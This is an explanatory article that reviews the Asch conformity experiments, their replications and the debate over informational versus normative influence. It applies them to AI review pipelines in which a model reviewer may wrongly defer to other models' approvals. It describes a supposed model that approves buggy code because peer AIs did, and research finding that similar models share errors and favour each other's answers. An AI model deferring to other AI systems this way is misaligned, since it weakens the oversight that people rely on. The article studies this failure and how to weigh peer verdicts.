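# Asch Conformity Experiments as a Test of Whether AI Reviewers Defer to Other AI Systems

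## The Asch experiments, their replications and the question they raise for AI reviewers

In the Asch conformity experiments, which the American psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s, one person answered an easy question aloud after a group had all given the same wrong answer. Asch measured how often that person went along with the group. Researchers now put language models in the same position, because AI systems often check work after seeing other AI systems' verdicts on it. For example, a company might want to check a proposed change to a program before it goes live. Four models have approved the change, and a fifth receives it along with their verdicts. The change contains a bug that the fifth model would report if it saw the code alone. If it approves the change anyway, the company learns nothing from the fifth approval.

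A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a task, carries out each action the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the result, until the model gives a final answer. During the task, information about other agents reaches the model only through its input, usually as a few lines of text. In a review pipeline, AI systems check, grade or approve the work of other AI systems. In an independent panel, each reviewer sees only the work, and software counts the votes. In a sequence, each reviewer also sees the earlier verdicts. In a discussion, reviewers post their answers, read one another's and answer again, perhaps for several rounds. In other pipelines, one agent summarizes all the reviews and decides.

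Only the independent panel keeps the reviewers' verdicts separate. Suppose each of five reviewers, working alone, misses a certain bug three times in ten, and their misses are unrelated. All five will miss it about one time in 400. If the last four repeat the first reviewer's verdict, the pipeline will miss the bug three times in ten, as a single reviewer would, but cost five times as much.

### Asch's main experiment

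Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, described the procedure in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. A student recruited a fellow student, telling him that an experiment on visual discrimination needed one more person. The newcomer, whom Asch called the critical subject, found the rest of the group waiting in the room or the corridor. When the experimenter appeared, they all sat down in two rows, and the others left the critical subject the second-to-last seat in the speaking order, so that he would hear every answer except one before giving his own. He did not know that everyone else was a confederate, the psychologists' term for a helper working for the experimenter.

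The experimenter stood two white cards on the ledge of the blackboard. The left card had one vertical black line, the standard. The right card had three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of which was exactly as long as the standard. Each person in turn had to call out the number of the matching line. The group made 18 such comparisons in about 20 minutes. On six of them, the neutral trials, the confederates gave the right answer. Asch put two of these at the start so that the group would seem trustworthy. On the other twelve, the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line. In this field, "critical trial" means any trial on which the majority gives a wrong answer.

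The wrong lines were visibly different from the standards, which were 3, 5 and 8 inches long. The differences ranged from 3/4 of an inch to 1 3/4 inches. Asch made the twelve critical trials from three sets of lines, using each set four times. For each set, the confederates chose the less inaccurate wrong line twice and the more inaccurate one twice. With the 3-inch standard, for instance, they chose a line of 3 3/4 inches on one trial and a line of 4 1/4 inches on another.

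The confederates put no pressure on the subject beyond their answers. Asch told them to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue, look straight at the subject or feign surprise at what he said. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

In all, 123 white male students aged 17 to 25, from three colleges, went through this procedure. To find out how hard the lines were to judge when there was no group pressure, Asch had another 37 students write down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Without this control group, nobody could tell errors caused by the majority from ordinary misjudgements.

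The controls got 0.7 per cent of the critical comparisons wrong, and 35 of the 37 made no errors. The subjects who faced a majority got 36.8 per cent wrong, or an average of 4.4 out of 12. These subjects could see the lines well. On the neutral trials, where the majority was right, they made three errors in 738 judgements.

Asch found that conformity varied widely between subjects: 24 per cent never erred, while 27 per cent erred between eight and twelve times, including six men who followed the majority on all twelve critical trials. Error rates also varied between trials. The first critical trial drew the fewest errors, 17.1 per cent, and the fourth drew the most, 54.5 per cent, when the group matched an 8-inch line with one of 6 3/4 inches. Timing explains some of that gap, since 35 per cent of subjects erred on the opening comparison when it was repeated in the second half. But four of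 the six repeated trials gave nearly the same rate both times. A single conformity rate is therefore an average over particular questions in a particular order, and an experimenter who used only the easiest or only the hardest of Asch's cards would have found a different rate. Conformity rates measured in language models likewise depend on which questions the experimenter picks.

Most of the answers, 63.2 per cent, were correct and went against the group. Asch regarded this as a main result and concluded that the lines had influenced his subjects more than the majority had. Textbooks have mostly dropped this result. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, describes a survey of 20 introductory texts by the psychologist Richard Griggs: 14 gave the share of answers that followed the majority, and one gave the larger share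 that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about three-quarters of subjects conformed at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent defied the group at least once. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, also criticises this selective emphasis and sees it as part of a wider preference in social psychology for gloomy findings.

*The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) argues that Asch's set-up was close to ideal for producing conformity. A subject who dissented risked immediate ridicule, while a wrong answer about a line did him no harm and betrayed no belief he cared about. Even so, subjects resisted the majority in two answers out of three. That is a fair correction to the popular story, but it does not shrink the effect, which should be measured against the control group. The majority raised the error rate from under 1 per cent to over a third. A company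 adding a fifth reviewer likewise wants to know how much the reviewer's error rate changes when it can see the other verdicts. A reviewer that resists two times in three would be a poor choice if it almost never erred alone.

### Group size and the single ally

Asch then changed the size of the majority. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, gives the share of wrong answers for groups of one to 15 opponents:

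| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (per cent) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

Nearly all of the rise in conformity comes as the number of opponents grows from one to three. Conformity stays flat with more opponents, and Asch concluded that the size of the opposition matters only up to a point.

Unanimity mattered much more. In one version Asch gave the subject a truthful partner, either a second uninformed subject or a confederate told to answer correctly throughout. Errors fell to a quarter of their level against a unanimous group. (FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, gives a lower figure of 5 per cent.) The subjects later spoke warmly of their partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

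A truthful partner both breaks the unanimity and adds a second vote for the right answer. Asch separated these effects by adding a dissenter who was also wrong. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the one in between, errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's milder one. When the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority, errors dropped to 9 per cent, about as low as with a truthful partner. This is strong evidence against the idea that subjects were just counting votes for each line. The milder dissenter helped less, perhaps because his answer offered subjects a comfortable compromise.

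In one version, Asch had a partner answer correctly for six trials and then join the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When the partner switched, errors jumped at once to about the level of subjects who had never had an ally. Asch suspected that the desertion itself was raising errors, so in another version the partner left the room instead, having said beforehand that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose again, but by less. In a review discussion, the counterpart to the deserter is a model that objects in the first round and withdraws its objection in the second.

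Asch also tried to find a mistake so glaring that nobody would accept it, but some subjects went along with the group even when the lines differed by seven inches.

### What happened when others repeated it

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) is a meta-analysis of the replications, meaning that it statistically pools their results. It includes only experiments that used Asch's line task and in which a lone adult faced a unanimous wrong majority of at least two. Some used live confederates, while others seated participants in separate booths and showed them false signals of the rest of the group's answers. The meta-analysis covers 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants; 97 of the experiments were American.

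The average error rate was 29 per cent, and individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. The closest replications, which used Asch's exact lines and live confederates, averaged 25 per cent, compared with his 37 per cent. So the effect is real, but it is usually about two-thirds of the textbook figure.

Bond and Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Their estimated slope amounts to roughly a third of a standard deviation over four decades. They found no sign that students had become more independent in the Vietnam years and more compliant afterwards, as the psychologist Knud Larsen had proposed. Conformity in the American experiments was higher when the majority was larger, when more of the participants were women and when the wrong lines were closer to the right one. It was lower when participants would regard the majority as outsiders. Across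 countries, people in collectivist societies, where the group's goals tend to come before the individual's, conformed more than people in individualist ones, and these cultural measures predicted conformity better than majority size did.

The meta-analysis only partly supports Asch on majority size. Bond and Smith found that three curves fitted the American data about equally well: an S-shape, a curve on which each extra opponent adds less than the one before, and a straight line. Over a third of all the experiments had used a majority of exactly three, largely because Asch had said that three was enough, and another sixth had used eight, which left little data to distinguish the curves. Asch's own largest group also varied in size, with between 10 and 15 confederates. The finding that more opponents produce more conformity is well supported, but the claim that the effect stops growing at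 three rests mainly on Asch's own series.

Together, these factors explained less than a fifth of the variation among the American experiments. Bond and Smith suspected that some of the rest came from participants who had seen through the deception, which is hard to keep up in any version of the experiment.

The best-known failure to replicate Asch's result came from Britain. Perrin and Spencer repeated the experiment with students around 1980 and found almost no conformity, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. They called Asch's result a "child of its time", a product of the anxious and conforming America of the early 1950s. But Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a teaching handout, reports that conformity was close to Asch's level when they tested young offenders with probation officers as the confederates. Bond and Smith also record much higher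 conformity among the unemployed West Indian participants than among the white students. All these groups lived in the same country in the same years, so it is hard to accept time and place as the whole explanation. A young man on probation has far more to lose by contradicting probation officers than a student has by contradicting other students.

Other British teams got mixed results over the next decade. One found a low level of conformity and attributed the difference from Perrin and Spencer's result to the national cohesion that followed the Falklands War. At least two more found levels comparable to Asch's. Bond and Smith criticize such explanations because nobody had measured cohesion or the other supposed causes before appealing to them. They also point out that Asch's early results had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Many of the historical fluctuations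 that psychologists had explained may therefore have been noise, although noise of that size can't account for a rate near zero.

Confederates are a weak point in the experiment because some people act better than others. *Asch's "conformity study" without the confederates* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai did without them in 2010. They tested 104 people in Japan in groups of four, all wearing filter glasses like those for 3-D films. Three of the four wore identical glasses, while the other person's filters showed a different picture on the same screen, so that a different line appeared to match. Everyone reported honestly, and the person with the different glasses always spoke third, after hearing two people contradict what he or she saw. Women in that position went along with the others on an average of 3.44 of twelve critical trials, compared with 4.41 in Asch's experiment,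 but men were not swayed.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the difference between the sexes. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, count 16 women and only ten men in the minority position. The groups also consisted of acquaintances, whereas most later versions of the experiment used strangers. In a comment beneath the Association for Psychological Science's *Asch Lives On* (2011), someone who describes the study as their own adds that conformity was no lower when the majority was split. If that held up in larger samples, it would contradict Asch's most striking result.

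When the participants wore glasses, people in the majority made mistakes too. In *The Minority Confederate Induced Errors of the Majority Members*, Mori, Miyazawa and colleagues consider whether the filters had made the lines harder to judge or whether friends were erring on purpose to save the odd one out from embarrassment. They ran a follow-up over video chat, without glasses and with lines in Asch's original proportions. On the second comparison, before any confederate had given a wrong answer, 23 of 73 students chose the wrong line. The researchers could not find out why. Asch's controls had an error rate of only 0.7 per cent on such lines, so an experimenter who used that figure as a baseline would have wrongly attributed the students' errors to group pressure.

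Franzen and Mader ran the largest recent replication, at the University of Bern in 2021. They recruited 210 people and kept 202 for the analysis. Each participant sat fifth in a row of six, with five confederates, and judged ten sets of lines, six of them critical. The error rate on the critical trials was 33 per cent, while almost nobody erred on the neutral trials. They call this a perfect replication of Asch, which is a little generous, since they had no group judging the lines alone and made some of the comparisons deliberately difficult.

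Franzen and Mader also paid a randomly chosen half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a fee of 20 francs. These participants had an error rate of 25 per cent. The payment reduced conformity, but most of the effect remained. One franc is a small sum, as they acknowledge, and a larger reward might reduce conformity further.

The same participants then answered yes or no to five political questions, again after hearing the confederates, whose answers were randomly assigned. When the confederates all said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed; when they all said no, 29 per cent did. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and note that it is close to the result with lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The 33 per cent found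 with lines is the share of answers that were wrong, while the 38 is the difference in agreement between participants whose group said yes and those whose group said no. It therefore combines the group's influence in both directions, and nobody answered alone to show what people would have said without a group. The effect is still large, even though people might expect to answer such questions from conviction.

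### Evidence or approval

Asch's subjects could have gone along with the group because they took its answers as evidence of what was true, which is called informational influence. They could also have done so to gain the group's approval or avoid standing out, whatever they believed, which is called normative influence.

The distinction comes from Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, who thought both influences operated in Asch's experiment. Several people with good eyesight and no apparent reason to lie agree about a simple fact. If the subject could not see for himself, he might be certain they were right. They may also laugh at him if he disagrees. An error rate of 36.8 per cent is compatible with almost any mixture of the two influences, so psychologists turned to other evidence, beginning with Asch's own interviews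 and a version of the experiment with written answers. Comparing published studies has not settled the question. Bond and Smith expected less conformity where the majority could not learn the participant's answer and so could not mock it, but the 14 experiments of that kind showed no significant difference.

The experiment is easy to adapt to language models, and researchers ran many such trials in 2025 and 2026. The target model, the one under test, takes the place of the critical subject, and scripted peers, whose answers the experimenter fixes in advance, replace the confederates. The solo answer, which the target model gives to the same question when it sees no peers, replaces the control group. Asch had to compare different people because a person who has already judged a pair of cards remembers the judgement. With a model, the experimenter can make a better comparison by starting the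 same model afresh and asking it the same question with and without the peers. Wrong deference occurs when the target model gives up a correct solo answer for the majority's wrong one.

Suppose the fifth reviewer of the code change, a model, goes along with the other four and approves the bug. If it treated their approvals as evidence, it may have followed a sensible rule that happened to fail, since four competent reviewers are usually right about a piece of code. The remedy would then be to adjust how much weight it gives the approvals and to check whether the four reviewers worked independently. If the model was instead avoiding disagreement, better information about the other reviewers would not help, because their reliability was never the reason it agreed. It is also unclear what social approval could mean to a system that doesn't know the other reviewers and, in most pipelines, won't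 remember the review afterwards.

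## How human experiments separate persuasion from social pressure

Asch's error rate doesn't distinguish subjects who believed the group from those who only feared its ridicule. It can also miss persuasion, because a subject may come to believe the group is right and still report what he sees.

To separate persuasion from social pressure, an experimenter has to change something that affects only one of them. For example, hiding subjects' answers from the group should reduce conformity caused by fear of ridicule, but subjects who believe the group is right have no reason to change their answers.

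### Hiding the answer

Asch had 14 subjects write their answers while the confederates answered aloud. Each subject arrived to find a session apparently under way. The experimenter gave an excuse for leaving him out of the spoken answers, offered him the usual seat and asked him to write instead. The experimenter said he was interested in timing and used a metronome to signal each person's turn, so the subject wrote only after hearing every confederate but the last.

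When subjects wrote their answers instead of speaking, errors fell to 12.5 per cent, from 36.8 per cent in the main experiment. Controls, who faced no majority, erred 0.7 per cent of the time, so the majority added 36.1 percentage points when subjects spoke and 11.8, about a third as much, when they wrote. The errors also became milder. On trials where the confederates chose the worst line, 81 per cent of the errors in the main experiment matched theirs, while the subjects who wrote made ten errors, all of them choosing the less inaccurate wrong line.

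The experiment can't establish that exactly two-thirds of Asch's effect was pressure and one-third was persuasion. With so few subjects, Asch could not conclusively establish the difference from the main experiment. All but one of the 14 also assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so they still expected one person to see whether they disagreed. They said this had not affected them, but Asch gave that little weight because his subjects generally failed to notice how much their circumstances had helped them stay independent. Some of the remaining third of the effect may therefore be pressure too. The subjects might also have erred less even if they had had to speak, because a latecomer whom the experimenter has excused from the group's task is not quite a member of the group.

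Deutsch and Gerard ran a larger set of comparisons with 101 students at New York University. They used three confederates, all strangers to the subject. Each student judged 18 sets of lines while the lines were in view and 18 from memory. Twelve trials in each series were critical, so a student could make up to 24 errors.

In the face-to-face condition, the student sat with the confederates and answered aloud. In the anonymous condition, four real subjects sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while an accomplice controlled lamps that supposedly showed each of them the other three's choices. The experimenter told each subject that they were "Subject 3" and that the numbers had nothing to do with where they sat, so that nobody could connect an answer with a person. A third condition added a prize to the anonymous arrangement. Every member of the five most accurate of twenty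 groups would win Broadway tickets, and each individual's errors would count against the group.

Other students wrote down their own answer to each comparison before learning anyone else's. Some used an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away. Others signed the sheet and knew the experimenter would collect it. A third group wrote on a Magic Pad, a tablet that wipes clean when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased each answer after the trial. The table shows the average number of errors that followed the majority.

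| Condition | Lines in view | From memory | Total out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, nothing written first | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, nothing written first | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with group prize | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, Magic Pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Face to face, unsigned sheet | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Anonymous, unsigned sheet | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
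| Face to face, signed sheet | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

Anonymity alone cut errors by only about a sixth, and by less when the lines were in view. Deutsch and Gerard report that the difference was statistically significant and attribute it to normative influence. They attribute the remaining errors to informational influence, because Asch's controls had made almost none. Both inferences are weak. Questionnaires showed afterwards that many of the students had not realized their answers were anonymous, so the condition probably left some pressure in place. Asch's controls could see the lines as they answered, and Deutsch and Gerard had no solo group, so we don't know how many mistakes their students would have made alone from memory.

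The most surprising result came from the prize, which rewarded accuracy yet more than doubled the errors. Seven of the 15 students in that condition said, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, while nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that belonging to a group, even one so artificial, greatly increases normative influence. Someone might object that people competing for tickets look more carefully, so their agreement is better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard answer that the others would have seemed equally able and willing to judge correctly in both conditions. The remarks about obligation favour their reading, although about half the students in the prize condition made none.

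Writing an answer first reduced errors in every version. Deutsch and Gerard attribute this to a competing normative influence, the wish to be true to one's own judgement, which is stronger when other people might see that judgement. The erasable Magic Pad, the only method that made it obvious nobody else would read the answer, reduced errors least. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that students treated even the unsigned sheet as public because the writing stayed on the page.

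Prior commitment is a poor way to tell persuasion from pressure, because it may stop an anxious subject from giving in and may equally stop a persuaded one from misremembering what he first saw. Some of Asch's subjects told him they had found this defence for themselves and had begun choosing a line before the first man spoke, then sticking to it.

### Asking the subjects

Asch interviewed each subject alone straight after the session, at first without revealing the trick. The answers convinced him that people who made the same number of errors had often made them for quite different reasons.

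Some of the men who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. One man who erred ten times had poor physical coordination and had come to expect to do badly at such tests. The correct line often still looked best to him, but he assumed that the others knew better and said he did not mind differing from them, so his case is close to pure informational influence. Others had seen the lines clearly and knew they were suppressing what they saw, but desperately wanted not to appear peculiar. A very few seemed unaware of having yielded and insisted that they had always named the line that looked right. Asch thought it more likely that these men had become confused and adopted the group's judgement without noticing than that the lines had really changed in appearance for them.

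Persuasion and social pressure also turned up in the same person. A man whom Asch presents as a classic case of knowing compliance said he went along because he was probably wrong and did not want to make a fool of himself. Another subject, who gave eight wrong answers, described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." He had not wanted to be the only one disagreeing, but he had also worried about spoiling the experimenter's statistics. So a subject may want the experimenter's approval.

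Persuasion did not always produce an error, either. Asch describes several men who believed that the majority was right and still gave their own answers. One 18-year-old, who thought the fault probably lay in his eyesight or judgement, yielded only once. He explained that the experiment required an accurate answer, which he took to mean reporting what he saw. The man with poor coordination also believed the majority was right, but he concluded that he should give its answer. A subject's answer therefore depends on what he thinks he is being asked to report, as well as on what he believes.

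Asch treated the interviews with caution. He asked most of the questions before explaining the experiment, when subjects were guarded, and he changed the list as he went along. Subjects also underreported how often they had yielded. When he asked 58 of them how often they had gone along with the group against their own first choice, their estimates were too low by an average of four. None overestimated, as some would have if they had simply forgotten. Another 49 were asked how often they had disagreed with the group, and their estimates were too low by less than one. Asch attributed most of the gap to unwillingness to admit yielding. Subjects ashamed of yielding also have a motive to claim that the group convinced them, so the interviews may well overstate persuasion.

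Asking people to judge again in private can show who was persuaded only if they still trust the group. BCcampus' *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open psychology textbook, gives the usual view that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Asch showed the cards again to subjects who had erred six times or more, but only after telling them that the others had been answering wrongly on instruction. This time they all chose correctly, and some were astonished at their earlier answers. Anyone who had trusted the group would have dropped its answer after learning about the instructions, so the second test could not show who had been persuaded.

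Asch's colleague Dorothy Dinnerstein suggested asking subjects how long the lines looked to them rather than how long they were. Eight people's answers can be good evidence of a line's length, but they are poor evidence of how it looks to someone else. A subject who understood the instruction and still gave the group's answer would probably be hiding what he saw. Asch thought the procedure was worth trying.

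### Raising the stakes

Asch also tried reminding subjects that there was a right answer. He told 11 of them that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which of their answers were wrong, and he demonstrated this on the first comparison. The error rate was 36.7 per cent, almost the same as before. This result is consistent with either persuasion or social pressure, because a persuaded subject would expect the ruler to prove him right, and a subject who gave in to pressure would expect the rest of the group to be shown wrong too.

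Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, got a more informative result by varying both the reward and the difficulty of the task. As Franzen and Mader describe the design, ninety people did two eyewitness tasks, picking a man out of a line-up and describing male figures, after hearing two confederates agree on wrong answers. The tasks were easy for some participants and hard for others. Half could win $20 by finishing in the top 12 per cent for accuracy, and the rest had no reward for being right. The reward cut the error rate on the easy version by about half, to 15 per cent, but made people conform more on the hard version. Baron and colleagues found this increase again in a second study.

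Neither social pressure nor persuasion alone explains why the chance to win $20 reduced conformity on the easy version of the task but increased it on the hard one. A witness who knows which man he saw may name another to avoid disagreeing with the group. If that costs him a chance at $20, he should speak up more often. For a witness who barely saw the man, two people who agree are the best evidence available, so the more he wants to be right, the more closely he should follow them. If conformity were all social pressure, the reward should have reduced it on both versions. If it were all persuasion, the reward should not have led people to contradict a group they believed. The simplest explanation is that people conformed mainly because of social pressure when the questions were easy and mainly because the group persuaded them when the questions were hard.

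This argument has a gap, because a reward can also make people look harder. A witness who concentrates on an easy picture may stop needing the others' help, in which case the reward has reduced persuasion too. The rise in conformity on hard questions is harder to explain as social pressure, since a person who was only being polite would have no reason to conform more for money.

Franzen and Mader call the wider evidence on incentives inconclusive and note that Baron and colleagues' samples were small. Task difficulty explains some of the apparent conflict. In Franzen and Mader's own experiment, payment reduced conformity in judgments of lines, which people can mostly make without help. They also summarize an online experiment by Bhanot and Williamson in which 391 people answered trivia questions, where people are likely to need help, with the most popular answer displayed. Payment made participants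 choose that answer more often. But difficulty does not explain all of the conflict, because individual rewards also reduced conformity in a study of stock-price predictions, where nobody can be sure of the answer.

### Looking at the brain

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2005), in *Neurobiological Correlates of Social Conformity and Independence During Mental Rotation*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to look for evidence that a majority changes what people see. This method tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity. The researchers reasoned that a conscious decision to go along with the majority should alter activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while a change in perception should alter activity further back, in the occipital and parietal regions that handle vision and space.

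Before entering the scanner, each participant met four actors posing as fellow volunteers and practised the task with them. The task was to decide whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object from different angles or two objects that were mirror images. On a third of the main trials the participant first saw a unanimous wrong answer from the group, on a third a unanimous right one, and on the rest no answers. In a separate round, computers replaced the actors. Deutsch and Gerard had already pointed out that such a comparison is useful because people may defer to a measuring instrument they trust without any social pressure.

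The 32 participants in the analysis made errors on 13.8 per cent of trials when they saw no outside answers. The error rate rose to 41 per cent when other people gave wrong answers and to 32 per cent when computers did. The computers thus raised the error rate about two-thirds as much as the people did, although computers cannot disapprove of anyone. This fits the idea that persuasion accounts for more of the conformity when a task is hard, since mentally rotating these shapes is much harder than comparing Asch's lines.

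The remaining nine percentage points plausibly reflect social pressure, especially since participants afterwards rated the people and the computers about equally accurate. This is not certain, because the instructions said that the computer used "a simple algorithm", so participants might reasonably have counted four matching computer answers as one opinion and four matching human answers as several.

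The scans gave some support to the perceptual explanation. When participants went along with a wrong answer from people, parts of the visual cortex and the right intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, were more active than when they went along with the computers. The frontal regions showed no such difference. When participants went against the people rather than the computers, there was more activity in the right caudate, which responds to events that stand out, and the right amygdala, which is often active during negative emotion. Berns and colleagues take the amygdala result as a sign that standing alone is unpleasant, but call it tentative because the area was so small.

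These results don't show that the shapes looked different to people who conformed. The same regions might be more active because someone is rechecking the drawings or trying to make them fit the group's answer. Berns and colleagues found no difference in these regions between people and computers before the shapes appeared, which counts against a general tendency to pay people more attention but does not rule out extra effort once the shapes were on the screen. The lack of a frontal difference is also weak evidence, because participants conformed on only five or six trials each, and the researchers acknowledge they could have missed a real effect. The comparison also subtracts the computers' influence from the people's, which removes any persuasion the two had in common.

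The participants' own explanations did not settle the matter either. Of the 29 who filled in a questionnaire, 59 per cent said they had sometimes been unsure and gone with the majority. Only one admitted to following the group while sure of a different answer, which is likely an undercount given Asch's experience with such questions.

Later brain-scanning studies tested conformity in matters of taste rather than fact. *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity* (2009) reports that people adjusted their ratings of faces towards the group's. Disagreement with the group triggered a brain response resembling a prediction error, which in theories of learning is the signal produced when an outcome differs from what the brain expected. *Following the Crowd*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work in which men who learned how their peers had rated women's faces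 changed their own ratings, and their brains' response in regions linked to reward changed too. These findings make it less likely that people merely pretend to agree. But a man can come to like a face because others like it without treating their opinion as evidence of any fact, so the studies provide little evidence about why Asch's subjects gave in.

### A majority that is not in the room

After the experiment with written answers, Asch suggested a version without the majority in the room. The experimenter would tell the subject how a group of others had judged the lines, then ask for his own judgement. Comparing the result with the original experiment would show how much of the effect came from knowing that others disagreed and how much from sitting among them. Bhanot and Williamson's online experiment came close to this, since its participants saw a popular answer but never met the people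 who had chosen it.

A language model is in much the same position when its prompt, the text it receives as input, includes other reviewers' decisions. Taking the group out of the room does not remove every source of social pressure, however. Asch had 14 subjects write down their answers so that the group could not hear them, but 13 still expected the experimenter to compare their answers with the majority's. A prompt can also specify who will read the model's answer.

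## When a reviewer is right to follow the majority

A reviewer can be right to change its verdict after reading other reviewers' verdicts. If four competent reviewers have each read a piece of code and found no bug, a fifth has some evidence that the code is correct. A model that never changed its answer would never follow a wrong majority, but it would also keep every error its peers could have corrected. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) uses Willis's 1965 distinction between independence, which means judging each peer's claim on its merits, and anticonformity, which means refusing to change one's answer. A test that only counts changed answers gives anticonformity the best score.

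A test therefore needs a standard for warranted deference. Deference is warranted when the majority's answers are good enough evidence to justify the reviewer changing its own. It can still be wrong, because the majority may be mistaken even when the reviewer had good reason to believe it.

### Weighing the verdicts

Bayes' rule is the standard for deciding when a reviewer is right to follow the majority. It multiplies the odds between two possibilities by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second.

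Suppose the question is whether a code change contains a bug, and that before anyone looks, the two answers are equally likely. The reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, and it reports a bug. That report is nine times as likely if there is a bug as if there isn't, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that the reviewer is right. Five peers, each right 80 per cent of the time, say there is no bug. Each of those verdicts is four times as likely if there is no bug, so each one divides the odds by four. This holds if the peers are independent, meaning that, for a given piece of code, one peer's mistake makes another's no more likely. The odds that the reviewer is right are then

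9 × (1/4)^5 = 9/1024,

a chance of under 1 per cent. The reviewer is the best judge in the group and should still give way.

Now suppose that one peer read the code and the other four repeated its verdict. The five verdicts count as one judgement, so the odds that the reviewer is right are 9 × 1/4 = 9/4, or a 69 per cent chance, and it should keep its answer.

| Independent peers who disagree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
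|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reviewer is right (per cent) | 90 | 69 | 36 | 12 | 3 | 0.9 |

The break-even number of peers, n, satisfies 4^n = 9, so n is about 1.6. This number depends heavily on how accurate the peers are. If each were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be 5.4, and the reviewer should keep its own answer even if five peers disagreed with it.

The result also depends on how common bugs are. If only one change in ten contains a bug, the reviewer's report brings the odds to even, and a single dissenting peer makes the report more likely wrong than right. The calculation should also use the reviewer's confidence on the question in front of it, because 90 per cent is an average over many pieces of code. On a glaring bug the reviewer might be right 999 times in 1,000, and five independent peers who disagreed would then leave it with roughly an even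 chance of being right.

Peers' answers can stop being independent even when no one is careless. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) sets out the standard argument, in which equally accurate agents answer in turn and each sees the earlier answers. The first reports what it found, and so does the second, because at worst it has one finding against another. If the first two agree, the third should repeat their answer whatever it found, because their two findings outweigh its one. Everyone after that is in the same position, and the result is called an information cascade. Five unanimous answers may therefore contain only two independent judgements. If so, the reviewer in the worked example would have a 36 per cent chance of being right.

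People can also share a source without copying each other. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) gives the example of two friends who both say that an acquaintance is rude. If one is only repeating the other, her opinion adds little, though not nothing, since she presumably has some reason to trust her friend. If both saw him being rude to the same waiter, their agreement also adds little, even if they never discussed it. Language models that learned from much the same text may be in a similar position.

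### How independent AI reviewers are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

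If peers in an Asch trial made unrelated mistakes, their agreement would be even stronger evidence on a multiple-choice question than on a yes-or-no question, because their wrong answers would be spread over several options. Language models choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that.

Counting agreements would exaggerate how alike two models are, because two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure to correct for this. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. They sorted 130 models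 into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the judges still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Such a judge may approve an error because it would have made the same one, and a second, similar judge may approve it too.

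Statisticians express the loss of independence as an effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

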